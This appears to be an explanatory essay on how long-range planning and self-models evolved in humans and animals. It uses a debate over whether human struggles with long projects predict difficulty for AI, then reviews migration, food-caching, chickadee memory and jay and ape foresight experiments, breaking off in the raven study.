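# Long-Range Planning and Stable Self-Models: Their Evolution in Humans and Animals, and Human Coherence as a Benchmark for Artificial Agents

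## The claim that evolution made humans coherent

Long-range planning means choosing what to do now based on results expected weeks, months or years ahead. A self-model is an animal's or machine's representation of itself. Psychologists, biologists and archaeologists study both in people and other animals to work out when and why they arose. AI researchers have recently taken up the same questions because they want to know how hard it will be to build a machine that can stay on one project for months, and humans are the obvious comparison.

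Some people argue that evolution had a very long time to make humans good at long projects, and humans are still not very good at them, so the ability must be hard to produce by any method. Others answer that there was little selection for this ability, so human failings are poor evidence about machines. Both arguments appear, in a few lines each, in a 2023 blog post and its comments.

### The post and the replies

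In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. He suggested a scale of time because he thought it unhelpful to treat AGI as a single threshold. He calls an AI a "t-AGI" if most experts, working for a time t, would do worse than it does on the majority of cognitive tasks. Ngo explained in the comments that the time limit applies only to the humans, and the AI can take any amount of time. He chose experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or programming is not well defined.

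A 1-second AGI would have to outdo people at tasks such as recognising the objects in an image or telling whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI would have to outdo them at most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing patients or giving legal opinions. A 1-month AGI would have to outdo them at supervising large projects and coherently carrying out medium-term plans, such as founding a startup. The scale more or less ends at a year. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take humans far longer, but Ngo held that people can almost always split them into parts that do not require a view of the whole.

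Ngo listed five brief intuitions for why the length of a task is such a good indicator of its difficulty for a machine. Four are about AI systems, including that training on long tasks takes more computing power and time. The other is about humans. He called coherence over time "a very difficult problem" that humans still struggle with, even though evolution "optimized us hard for this". He qualified the claim about evolution with "I assume" and offered no evidence for it.

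A commenter questioned that assumption, asking whether humans in the ancestral environment had needed to stay coherent for more than a day. "Ancestral environment" commonly means the conditions in which human ancestors lived, as foragers, for most of the species' history. The commenter did not elaborate, but the worry is presumably that if foragers could get by dealing with each day as it came, those who could hold to a purpose for months would have left no more descendants than those who could not.

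The answer was yes. People had to plan many months ahead to choose where to live, where to hunt and how to raise their children. According to the same reply, animals normally needed to plan far ahead well before farming, and the ability would have been useful early in evolutionary history, though it is less clear which animals plan intentionally.

The commenter who wrote the longest reply disagreed. They thought that an AI working for several months has to be coherent in the way human experts are today, and that this is quite distinct from the coherence evolution favoured before "behavioural modernity". Archaeologists use that term for a package of symbolic and technical behaviour that they once dated to about 50,000 years ago. The date is now disputed, but the commenter relied on it to argue that 50,000 years with "the abstract thinking toolkit" was too little time for evolution to produce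 much skill in planning complex tasks.

In this reply, the commenter also conceded that evolution did optimise hard for *some* kind of coherence, including a persistent self-schema (a lasting set of beliefs about what one is like), stable attitudes, emotional and behavioural patterns, attachments to others, and access to long-term memory. The commenter did not expect this older coherence, plus whatever the short recent period added, to help modern people much with long and complex plans. Human struggles with such plans, the commenter concluded, are therefore not good evidence that an AI for long tasks is much harder to build than an AI for short ones. The other person answered "Ah, perhaps," and the exchange ended there.

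Nobody in the discussion cited a study, but nearly every step of the argument is a checkable factual claim about what foragers needed, what other animals do, how quickly selection can act, or how badly humans actually perform.

Another commenter on the post objected that tasks of the same length can require different abilities. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person a month, and the commenter said AI might soon manage it. A month of original design work on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, requires an engineer to develop new concepts and learn how each design choice affects the rest. The commenter thought such work would stay beyond language models (AI systems trained mainly on text) without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together than one would think without his framework.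 The objection matters for the argument about evolution because a machine that keeps to its goal might still fail at a month-long job if it cannot learn as it works.

### The terms

In the thread, the question was about coherence, the reply was about planning, and the concession was largely about the self, but no one pointed out that the subject had changed.

Coherence over time means acting toward the same goal for a long period, without drifting or undoing earlier steps. Someone who decides in January to learn to drive, takes lessons every week and passes the test in June has been coherent for five months. Saving for a car all spring and then spending the money on a holiday in July is incoherent in this sense, even if the holiday was a reasonable choice.

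Planning is choosing what to do now by representing what each option would lead to and comparing them. A traveller is planning when she imagines the Friday traffic and leaves home an hour early because she would rather wait on the platform than miss the train. Planning and coherence often go together, but either can occur alone. People make excellent plans and drop them within the week, and they also pursue one goal for years with little planning of their own, out of habit or because an employer expects them every morning. So the reply about hunting grounds does not quite answer the question. A band that pictured the winter and chose its winter camp in summer was planning months ahead, but how much coherence this required depends on what the band then had to do to carry out the plan, and for how long.

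A self-model is any internal representation a system has of itself, from its body's position to its character and history. A person who touches her nose with her eyes shut relies on a model of where her hand and face are. If she turns down a job that starts at five in the morning because she knows she works badly before eight, she relies on beliefs about her character, which are part of her self-schema. The commenter granted that evolution favoured a persistent self-schema. That claim is about beliefs of this kind, so evidence about body position would not settle it.

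The whole dispute depends on what "selected for" means. A trait was selected for a certain effect if it spread, or stayed common, because that effect helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Hearts, for example, were selected for pumping blood. The thumping noise they make is a by-product, a trait that exists because it comes with another trait that selection favoured. A cultural product is something people acquire from one another through teaching, imitation and institutions. Almost every adult in many countries can read, for example, but writing is far too recent for human brains to have evolved for it.

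Evolution "optimized" humans for coherence only if ancestral humans differed in how well they kept to long-term goals, some of that difference was heritable, and the more coherent left more descendants *because* they were more coherent. The fact that people today can keep to a five-year mortgage plan does not establish any of this. The ability might be a by-product of a general increase in memory or intelligence, or it might depend on calendars, contracts and banks.

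### Two arguments from the same weakness

Ngo's remark is a single sentence and he did not set out the inference in steps. Written out in full, the argument from strong selection goes like this:

1. Natural selection acted strongly, and for a long time, on the ability of human ancestors to stay coherent over long stretches.
2. Humans are still poor at it.
3. If strong selection over a long time leaves an ability poor, then that ability is hard for any optimiser to produce.
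4. Therefore AI systems that stay coherent over long tasks will be hard to build.

An optimiser, here, is any process that tries out variations and keeps those that do better by some standard. Natural selection is an optimiser, with reproduction as the standard. So is the training of a neural network, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical settings to reduce its errors. The third premise rests on the idea that a disappointing result from a long and powerful search is evidence that good solutions are rare or hard to reach, and that another search will probably face the same difficulty. The strength of this inference depends on how similar the two searches are.

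The argument from weak selection, in the same form:

1. The coherence that a months-long expert task demands differs from the coherence that selection favoured in human ancestors, and selection has had only about 50,000 years to act on the modern kind.
2. Humans are poor at the modern kind.
3. If selection has barely acted on an ability, one would expect humans to be poor at it whether it is intrinsically hard or intrinsically easy.
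4. Therefore human weakness at long tasks is not good evidence that AI systems for long tasks will be hard to build.

Both sides accept that humans do badly, but they disagree about why. The argument from strong selection, if it works, gives a reason to expect long tasks to be hard for machines. The argument from weak selection only removes that reason, so someone could accept it completely and still expect long tasks to be very hard for machines, for example because of Ngo's points about training.

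The concession about self-schemas and attachments makes the choice between the two less clear than the numbered steps imply. If people stay on a project for six months mainly because of loyalty to colleagues, a good memory and a settled idea of themselves as people who finish things, then the modern ability depends on traits that the commenter agrees were under strong selection. That would restore much of the case for strong selection. The older traits help less, and the recent date matters more, if the ability that counts is planning a complex sequence of steps and revising it as circumstances change.

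### The same reasoning elsewhere in AI

The appeal to weak selection is older than the comment thread. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it to explain why computers had mastered chess before they could see or walk, a contrast now called Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot* he wrote that survival had depended on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and that large parts of the brain had become efficiently organised for them. But rational thinking was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and humans were "not very good at it" in any absolute sense. He went further than the commenters, concluding that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, and only seems difficult because humans are such beginners at it.

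Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, tried to make this more precise in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He argued that an ability's age alone cannot determine how hard it is to replicate in a machine, because basic communication is an old skill and computers exchange information far faster than people do. On his account, an ability should be hard to replicate if it is old and if doing it better greatly increased reproductive success. He also argued that genes cannot specify the strength of each connection in the brain, because the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Genes can specify the brain's general architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but the rest has to come from experience within a lifetime. If that is right, selection for coherence could only have produced a creature disposed to *become*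 coherent, given a suitable upbringing.

Erdil proposed a rough test, which is that people should differ little in abilities under strong selection, such as metabolic efficiency, while in other abilities the best should be far ahead of the average, given the same training. He applied this to managing large organisations. He described this as a very new skill that humans are particularly bad at, and saw enormous differences between senior managers. He therefore expected AI to take over or speed up substantial parts of the work relatively early, though he thought that scarce training data and legal and social barriers would keep people in the jobs. Ngo lists supervising large projects among the tasks for a 1-month AGI. Both start from much the same observation about human weakness, but Ngo treats it as a reason to expect the work to be hard for AI, and Erdil as a reason to expect it to be easy.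 Erdil called his account speculative and said that the spread between people is only one signal among many.

Moravec's paradox can also suggest that long tasks will be hard for AI. Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, with Erdil among the speakers, used it to help explain why practical skills such as agency and common sense remain challenging for AI despite advances in reasoning. Agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world, is close to what Ngo meant by coherently carrying out a plan. The paradox's prediction about long projects therefore depends on whether one classes them with abstract reasoning, such as chess, which is easy for machines, or with practical skills, such as walking, which are hard.

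*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from the website Normal Tech, argues that nobody has tested the paradox empirically and that it seems true only because of the tasks AI researchers find interesting. Researchers pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or to those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving these out makes it seem that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. This criticism also bears on the arguments about coherence, because each depends on a general link between how an ability evolved and what human performance at it implies for machines.

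The essay also speculates about where Moravec's evolutionary story goes wrong. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on what animal brains learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could acquire without that foundation. The same could be true of carrying out a plan over months. If so, there would be no single answer to how long selection has worked on it, because it would depend on memory, attachment and abstract thought, which have very different ages.

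## Future-directed behaviour with and without a plan

In the exchange under Ngo's post, one person said that animals needed to plan far ahead well before farming. Many animals do act months before they benefit. A garden warbler leaves central Europe in late summer, while there are still insects to eat, and avoids a winter in which it would starve. This is future-directed behaviour, meaning any behaviour whose benefit comes later, whether or not the animal represents that benefit. It is planning only if the warbler leaves because it represents the coming winter and compares staying with going.

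The biologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about behaviour that are easy to confuse. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (Bennett, 2021) lists them: what a behaviour does for survival and reproduction, which mechanism in the animal produces it, how it develops in the individual, and by what steps it evolved. Migration serves to escape the winter, but the mechanism could be a plan, a learnt habit or an inherited response to day length.

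### Migration, hibernation and winter stores

Many migratory birds respond to changes in day length, and some also have an internal clock with a period of roughly a year. Eberhard Gwinner kept warblers for years in rooms where day length and temperature stayed constant and food was always available. Although they had no winter to escape, the birds still fattened and then hopped and fluttered at night, as caged migrants do when their wild relatives are travelling. Without seasons to correct it, their clock ran on a cycle of about ten months, so they grew restless at the wrong dates.

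The direction of travel is partly inherited too. Andreas Helbig crossed blackcaps from a population that migrates south-west with blackcaps from one that migrates south-east, and their young headed between the two directions. No parent had flown that route, and nothing at the end of it had attracted the young. In the 1950s Albert Perdeck caught thousands of starlings passing through the Netherlands in autumn and released them in Switzerland. Young birds on their first journey kept to the usual direction, and many ended up in southern France and Spain. Older birds tended to turn towards their normal winter range, so they had evidently learnt something about where it was. Heading for a familiar place does not require picturing the winter either.

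Hibernation has a similar basis in some species. Eric Pengelley and Kenneth Fisher kept golden-mantled ground squirrels at a constant temperature, with twelve hours of artificial light a day and plenty of food. About once a year the animals still put on weight, stopped eating and hibernated.

A squirrel can begin storing food without having lived through a winter or benefited from a store, although hiding a particular nut in a particular place looks deliberate. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels on liquid food in cages with bare floors, so they had never handled a nut or dug in soil. When he gave them nuts, they scratched at the hard floor, pushed the nut down with their snouts and moved their paws as if covering it with earth. An experienced squirrel might still use some foresight in choosing where to dig, which the experiment did not test.

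van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, a study of travel in wild apes, make the general point that innate rules may be enough even for behaviour on the scale of long-distance migration. They add that planning needs costly brain tissue, so one should expect it only where destinations change often and unpredictably and travel is expensive. Winter is very predictable. An inherited response to day length serves a warbler well because the same response worked for its ancestors over thousands of generations.

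### The digger wasp

Philosophers and cognitive scientists often use the digger wasp *Sphex* to show how mindless such behaviour can be. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her larvae, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls it inside. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few centimetres away while the wasp was underground. When she came out, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in. In the usual telling, the sight of the cricket at the entrance sets off the inspection, and the wasp does not know what it is for. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such blind routines.

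The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story through the literature and objected that people who repeat it leave out half of what Fabre reported. Fabre later tried the same trick on wasps from another colony, and after two or three rounds they pulled the cricket in without inspecting the burrow again, so the figure of forty does not hold for the whole species.

The fuller story does not show that *Sphex* plans, because the loop would also end if the wasp's response weakened with repetition, as responses do in many simple animals. The loop also does not prove that the wasp represents nothing. A burrow can collapse or be invaded while she is away, so checking it again after an interruption may be sensible. An observer cannot identify the mechanism just by seeing the routine repeat or stop.

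### Selection on memory in mountain chickadees

An animal may store food by instinct, but it must then find the food again. Mountain chickadees, small songbirds that live year-round in the mountains of western North America, each hide tens of thousands of food items in autumn and depend on them in winter. They find the food again at least partly by spatial memory, the memory for places. In the Sierra Nevada, Benjamin Sonnenberg, Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues have tested whether chickadees with better spatial memory survive longer.

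Their apparatus is a square frame with eight feeders, hung from trees. Each bird wears a leg band with a transponder that opens only one of the eight doors. The researchers count how many wrong feeders the bird visits before the right one. Guessing would produce about 3.5 errors per trial. Every trial ends with a seed, so a forgetful bird does not go hungry because of the test. After four days the researchers assign each bird a new feeder to test reversal learning, the ability to drop an old association and learn a new one.

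*Natural Selection and Spatial Cognition in Wild Food-Caching Mountain Chickadees* (2019) reports that at high elevation, adults did better on the spatial task than birds in their first year. Practice does not seem to explain the difference, because birds tested in both their first and second winters had not improved significantly. Many of the poor performers may instead have died before becoming adults. Consistent with this, first-year birds that survived to the next winter had done better on the task than those that did not.

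*Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2024) followed 227 birds through their lives. The birds lived 2.1 years on average, and the longest-lived reached eight. The statistical model predicted a lifespan of 3.1 years for birds with the best spatial memory and 1.2 years for those with the worst. Better memory was still associated with longer life among the 178 birds that survived their first winter, so early deaths alone do not explain the link. The species breeds once a year and lays about seven eggs, so two extra years could greatly increase a bird's number of offspring.

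Reversal learning did not predict lifespan among the 207 birds that took that test. This is some evidence against the possibility that healthy birds might both remember better and live longer with no causal link between the two, since one would expect general health to improve reversal learning as well. No one has altered the birds' memories and measured the effect on survival, so the evidence is still correlational, as Thornton and Boogert pointed out in *Animal Cognition* about the 2019 study.

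A comparison between elevations gives indirect support. In *Elevation-related differences in annual survival of adult food-caching mountain chickadees*, Benedict, Pitera and colleagues (2020) estimated that 65 per cent of adults survive each year at about 2,400 metres and 53 per cent at about 1,900 metres, although winters are harsher higher up. They attribute the difference to the first winter, which kills more of the poorly equipped birds at high elevation and leaves hardier adults. They measured survival but not memory, so the study cannot show that memory accounts for the difference.

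The differences in memory must also be heritable. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* (Vámos, McCallum and Shaw, 2025) describes the evidence on the heritability of mental traits in wild animals as scarce and mixed. In *The genetic basis of spatial cognitive variation in a food-caching bird*, Branch, Semenov and colleagues (2022) compared the genomes of 22 of the best-performing chickadees with those of 20 of the worst. Performance was associated with genes involved in the development of the hippocampus, a brain region needed for spatial memory. Their model attributed 92 per cent of the variation in performance to genetic differences, but they warned that this figure is probably too high and that the sample was small. They had almost no success predicting a bird's score from its genes. Better evidence comes from experiments that raise nestlings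 from different populations in identical conditions. According to the review *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, these experiments suggest that the differences between populations are genetic.

Together, these findings make a good case that natural selection has acted on a mental ability that benefits an animal months after it stores its food. Selection can act despite the delay because it depends only on which birds are alive to breed in spring. But the ability is memory for places, and a bird that hides seeds because the days are getting shorter, and looks for them when it is hungry, gains as much from a better memory as a bird that foresees winter would. The feeder experiments also tested memory over four days, not over a winter.

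Selection for such a delayed benefit may not make an animal more flexible, either. *Memory in wild mountain chickadees from different elevations* describes earlier work in which high-elevation birds had better spatial memory than low-elevation birds but were worse at reversal learning. This matters for the argument from strong selection in Ngo's thread, because even if ancestral humans who prepared for winter left more descendants, that would not show that selection favoured a general ability to carry out long plans.

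### Looking a few seconds ahead

The best evidence that animals represent what their actions will lead to comes from behaviour over much shorter periods. A rat that reaches a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks down one arm, then the other, before going on. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try the options without taking them.

Recordings from the hippocampus support that reading. Many neurons there each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers can infer from the firing pattern which place the brain is representing. Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when a rat paused at a choice point in a maze, the represented place moved ahead of the animal. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, connect this finding with planning, which in mammals seems to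 depend on the hippocampus working with the prefrontal cortex.

Activity that runs ahead of the rat's position shows that its brain represents places other than the one it is in, which is a large part of what planning requires. By the definition used here, the rat must also compare the outcomes and choose on that basis, and the activity alone does not show that it does either. The rat might be recalling earlier runs. The places are also only a few steps away, so the finding provides little evidence about planning for next week.

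Mugan and MacIver asked when such planning would be worth the effort. They simulated a prey animal crossing a grid towards safety while a predator hunted it. In some runs the prey planned each move by simulating its own possible moves and the predator's likely responses. It simulated up to 5,000 future states, using a search method that the game-playing program AlphaZero also uses. In other runs the prey acted from habit, choosing a complete path that had previously led to safety and following it to the end. The researchers took these paths from the planning prey's successful runs so that the habit-driven prey would not start with worse knowledge.

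In open spaces and in very cluttered ones, habit worked about as well as planning, because the successful escapes were much alike (along the edges, for instance). Planning worked better at intermediate levels of clutter, where patches of cover alternated with open ground, as in a savanna. There the prey could see the predator from far off and hide behind obstacles, and the best route depended on what the predator did. When the researchers restricted the prey's sight to one to five cells, planning lost its advantage. Prey that used habit in poorly connected areas and planned only when they entered well-connected ones survived about as often as prey that planned all the time.

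Based on these simulation results, Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning against a moving opponent became more valuable after vertebrates began moving onto land about 380 million years ago, since animals can see roughly a hundred times farther in air than in water. The simulation makes this plausible but doesn't show that it happened. The prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator, which real prey lack. Prey and predator also took turns moving, so the prey could plan without losing time. Habits in the simulation were unusually rigid, because the prey could not leave a path once it had chosen it. A real animal can learn to turn away whenever a predator appears on its left, without simulating the future, and such habits would presumably have reduced the advantage of planning.

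### Why longer plans cost more

If an animal has *b* options at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, there are *b* to the power *d* possible sequences of steps. The simulated prey could move in four directions, so looking six moves ahead gave 4 to the power 6, or 4,096, sequences, which is roughly what its limit of 5,000 states allowed. Looking seven moves ahead would have given 16,384. The shortest way to safety took fourteen moves, and 4 to the power 14 is about 268 million, so even the best planner in the simulation could not look all the way to its goal. It picked a promising start and planned again after every move.

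The number of possible sequences of actions grows with the number of decisions, not with the time they cover. A group of foragers choosing among three camps in each of four seasons has 81 (3^4) possible years to compare. They can do this because they treat "spend the winter in the valley" as a single step, although it takes thousands of actions. A creature that can plan in such large steps need not find it harder to plan months ahead than seconds ahead. But it has to know what each step usually leads to. Large steps also help less if success depends on details within them, such as whether the group dries enough meat in August to last until March.

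The number of possible sequences also limits learning by trial and error. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, consider an animal with ten possible behaviours. If only one sequence of three behaviours leads to food, the animal would need about 1,000 attempts on average to find it by blind search. For a sequence of ten, it would need about 10 billion. As an example, they cite wild chimpanzees that took nearly four years to learn to put the five basic actions for cracking nuts with stones in the right order.

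Animals avoid much of this search through chaining, a form of associative learning in which they learn the value of stimuli and responses without simulating the future. A gull that has found crisps in a bag comes to value the sight of the bag, and then learns behaviours that lead it to other bags. Each new link attaches to a stimulus that already has value, so the animal does not have to find the whole sequence at once. With ten possible behaviours at each of five steps, a blind search has to cover 100,000 sequences. An animal that learns one link at a time, starting from the end, might need only tens of attempts, provided it is often one step away from something it already values. The resulting behaviour can look planned, but the gull never needs to represent more than the next step.

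Lind and Jon-And argue that most animals could not represent a long sequence accurately. On their account, an animal's memory of something it has just perceived fades within seconds or minutes, and it retains stronger and weaker traces but no exact record of the order of events. A review of over 100 experiments fits this account. In one, zebra finches learnt to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB but not to patterns such as BBA. They then mostly ignored ABBA, which begins and ends with the same sound as ABA but has BBA as its last three sounds.

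Poor memory for sequences is compatible with the chickadees' memory for their stores, since a bird can remember a place for a long time without remembering the order in which it visited a thousand places. It also limits some kinds of planning more than others. A rat that knows how the parts of a maze connect can work out a route without having memorised a series of sights. The limit matters more when a plan's steps must happen in a particular order that the animal cannot work out from a mental map.

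### Telling instinct, habit and planning apart

To find out whether a behaviour is instinctive, researchers can raise an animal without the relevant experience and then present the trigger, as Eibl-Eibesfeldt did with his squirrels. If the animal performs the full behaviour at the first opportunity, it did not learn it. Researchers can also present the trigger when the animal has no need for the behaviour, as with the caged warblers.

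Habit and planning are harder to separate, because both normally lead to food. The standard method is to change the value of the outcome after the animal has learnt how to get it. A rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the rat sick after it eats the pellets, until it refuses them. When the rat can press the lever again, pressing delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn anything new from the result. If it presses less than before, it must be using some representation of what the lever produces. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit. Christopher Adams found that rats pressed less if they had been trained with 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had been trained with 500, so an act can begin as a choice based on its outcome and become a habit with practice.

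Passing this test shows that the animal connects an act with its outcome, which may involve looking only one step ahead. A test that requires a new route is more demanding. If a rat sees that the experimenter has blocked a corridor and takes the best remaining path on its first attempt, it has probably combined separate pieces of knowledge into a new sequence. Later attempts don't show this, because the animal may be repeating what worked.

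Over longer periods, the experimenter must also rule out that the animal is acting on a current need, or that it already values an object in the test because of earlier rewards. Lind and Jon-And point to models of associative learning that reproduce several results researchers had taken as evidence of planning. Experiments such as those in which jays store food for the next day's breakfast therefore need careful controls. A comparable test of winter storing would be very slow. The experimenter would have to let animals learn in summer that the coming winter will be different, for example that one kind of food will spoil, and then observe what they store that autumn. Each animal would have only one first attempt.

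## Experiments on planning for a need not yet felt

Testing whether animals plan when they store food for winter would take so long that psychologists have mostly studied whether they prepare for later the same day or the next morning. These experiments look for episodic foresight, which means imagining a particular future event and acting now because of it. Someone who packs an umbrella after picturing tomorrow's walk home in the rain has used episodic foresight, which someone who carries an umbrella every day doesn't need.

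The results help to show when episodic foresight evolved. If great apes have it, human ancestors probably had some of it before their line split from those of the other apes, and selection has had many millions of years to work on it. If some birds also have it, it probably evolved at least twice, which weakens the argument that foresight, at least over short periods, was very hard to evolve.

### Why the need has to lie in the future

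The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Doris Bischof-Köhler and Norbert Bischof, is that only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. A thirsty chimpanzee may walk a long way to a stream it cannot see, but on this view, one that has just drunk will do nothing about the thirst it will feel in the afternoon.

Researchers settled on this criterion because a present need can explain much behaviour without foresight. A hungry animal is attracted to food and to things it associates with food, so its current hunger can explain why it picks up a tool that has brought it food before. This explanation fails if the present and future needs differ. Suppose a jay has eaten peanuts until it no longer wants them, but stores more because it will want them tomorrow. Its present appetite would have led it to store something else.

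But acting without a present need does not prove foresight. Gwinner's caged warblers fattened for a migration they had no reason to make, and the rats that Adams trained longest kept pressing a lever for pellets they would no longer eat. So researchers also prefer to test behaviour that the species has no inherited tendency to perform, and they focus mostly on an animal's first attempt, before it can learn from the test.

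Endel Tulving, a psychologist who studied memory, based another test on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she cannot have any because she has not brought a spoon. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026), a review of research on how people and animals deal with time, describes passing this "spoon test" as recalling a specific past episode, imagining a possible future one and acting now to prepare for it. Tulving also required that the need arise in a different place or context.

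The girl may well want pudding while lying in bed, so the spoon test does not require her present and future desires to differ. Researchers have mostly tried to separate the two desires in experiments with jays. With apes and ravens, they have mostly adapted the spoon test, offering the animal an object that will be useful only later and somewhere else.

### Jays and the next day's breakfast

Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, worked with eight California scrub-jays, birds that store food in the wild. On six consecutive days each bird spent the early morning in one of two rooms. In one room it got breakfast, and in the other it got nothing for two hours. It could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening the birds could store food in both rooms for the first time. They put an average of 16.3 items in the room without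 breakfast and 5.4 in the other (p = 0.02).

The birds had eaten during the day, so they were presumably not very hungry when they stored the food. They had also never stored anything in these rooms before, so they could not have learnt that storing in one of them was more useful. In a second experiment, the jays always got one kind of food for breakfast in one room and a different kind in the other. They tended to store in each room the kind of food they had not been given there. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, concludes that results like these contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

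The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation, that jays may tend to store a food wherever they have not previously found it. Researchers call this compensatory caching (caching is storing food in hiding places). It would spread each kind of food widely, so a thief who raided one place would not get all of it. Wild American crows, for example, carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the trees before hiding them. A jay with this tendency would store food in the room without breakfast even if it had no idea that it might wake up there. The experiment could not separate the two explanations, because the room that had lacked food in the past was also the room that would lack it in the future.

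Other experiments changed the birds' appetites directly. Sérgio Correia and colleagues fed scrub-jays one food before they stored and another before they recovered their stores, so that each bird would want different foods at the two times. On the first trial, the jays stored less of the food they were already full of, as their present appetite would predict. On the second and third trials, they switched to storing the food they would want at recovery. Lucy Cheke and Nicola Clayton reported that Eurasian jays can also store food for a later desire that differs from their present one.

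The late switch by Correia's birds has another possible explanation. A jay that recovers a food it wants may remember storing it and so become more likely to store it again. This requires a good memory for past events but no ability to imagine future ones. It cannot explain the breakfast experiment, where the birds stored food only once. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis also disputed Correia's result, arguing that the birds had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable.

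*No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* reports two experiments in which birds could store food in trays that they would get back after different delays, between 7 minutes and 49 hours. The birds showed no preference for the trays that would come back earlier. One might expect such a preference if jays store food with a particular recovery in mind, but they may not mind waiting, or they may not represent the delay at all. Scrub-jays keep storing food even when they never recover any, so their persistence does not show which explanation is right.

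The breakfast result has not replicated well in other jays. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of memory for events in animals by Davies and Clayton (2024), lists Canada jays among the species that fail the test. Martin, Sherry and colleagues found that the Canada jays they tested stored more food in the room where food was usually available. Foresight predicts the opposite, and compensatory caching does not predict this result either.

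Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, designed an experiment in which the two explanations predict opposite choices. Clayton worked on both this study and the original one. Each bird visited three rooms in rotation over nine days, and food was available every other day. For example, a bird might visit room A on days 1, 4 and 7, room B on days 2, 5 and 8, and room C on days 3, 6 and 9, with food only on odd-numbered days. It would then find food once in B and twice in each of the other rooms. Compensatory caching predicts that it will store mostly in B. But if the pattern continues, A will be empty on day 10, B will have food on day 11, and C will be empty on day 12. A bird that expects this should store in A, or in A and C, but not in B.

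The jays showed neither compensatory caching nor foresight. One bird, for example, hid nine, eight and eight items in the three rooms. The researchers calculated the probability of several statistical models given the data. A model in which the birds ignored the differences between rooms had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for foresight. In an earlier version of the experiment with two kinds of food, the most probable model (0.997) was one in which each bird had its own favourite food and ignored the rooms.

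Only six birds completed each version, and each was tested once. Visits to a room lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours for Raby's scrub-jays, and the food in each room kept changing, which made the pattern harder to learn. Amodio and colleagues accept that the experiment could have missed all but very large effects. The results do not support foresight in Eurasian jays, but they also do not explain what the scrub-jays were doing. Explaining that would require repeating the breakfast experiment with scrub-jays, then varying it so that past and future shortages fall in different rooms.

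### Apes and ravens that save tools

Experiments with tools avoid the worry about food storing, because few animals have an inherited tendency to save tools. The design goes back to Wolfgang Köhler (not the Köhler of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis), who studied chimpanzees early in the twentieth century. His chimpanzees prepared for their own later actions, but always with the reward in sight. Osvath and Persson (2013) recount in *Great apes can defer exchange* that Köhler proposed putting the reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, then letting the animal into each room at a different time.

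Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) tested whether orangutans and bonobos would save a tool for later use. The apes first learnt to get a reward from an apparatus by inserting a tube. The researchers then blocked access to the apparatus and let each ape choose among several objects, of which only the tube would work. The ape then had to go to a waiting room, and the keepers cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later it could return and use the tube if it had brought it back. In a second experiment, the apes waited overnight, for 14 hours. In a third, they needed a hook to reach a bottle and waited an hour. The apes chose and brought back the right tool more often than chance would predict.

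Mulcahy and Call then tested whether the apes carried tools only because doing so had brought rewards. In a fourth experiment, an ape that brought back the hook received a reward but had no use for the hook. The apes came back with the right tool only 2 times out of 16. Mulcahy and Call inferred that reward for carrying a tool is not enough to produce the behaviour, and that the apes in the other experiments had been planning.

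Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), adapted the method for five hand-raised ravens, four of which took part in each half of the study. Ravens store food, but they rarely use tools in the wild, and nobody has seen wild ravens barter. In the tool half, the birds learnt to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and had a chance to learn that some other objects did not open it. In the bartering half, they learnt over 35 trials to trade a particular token to a person for food.

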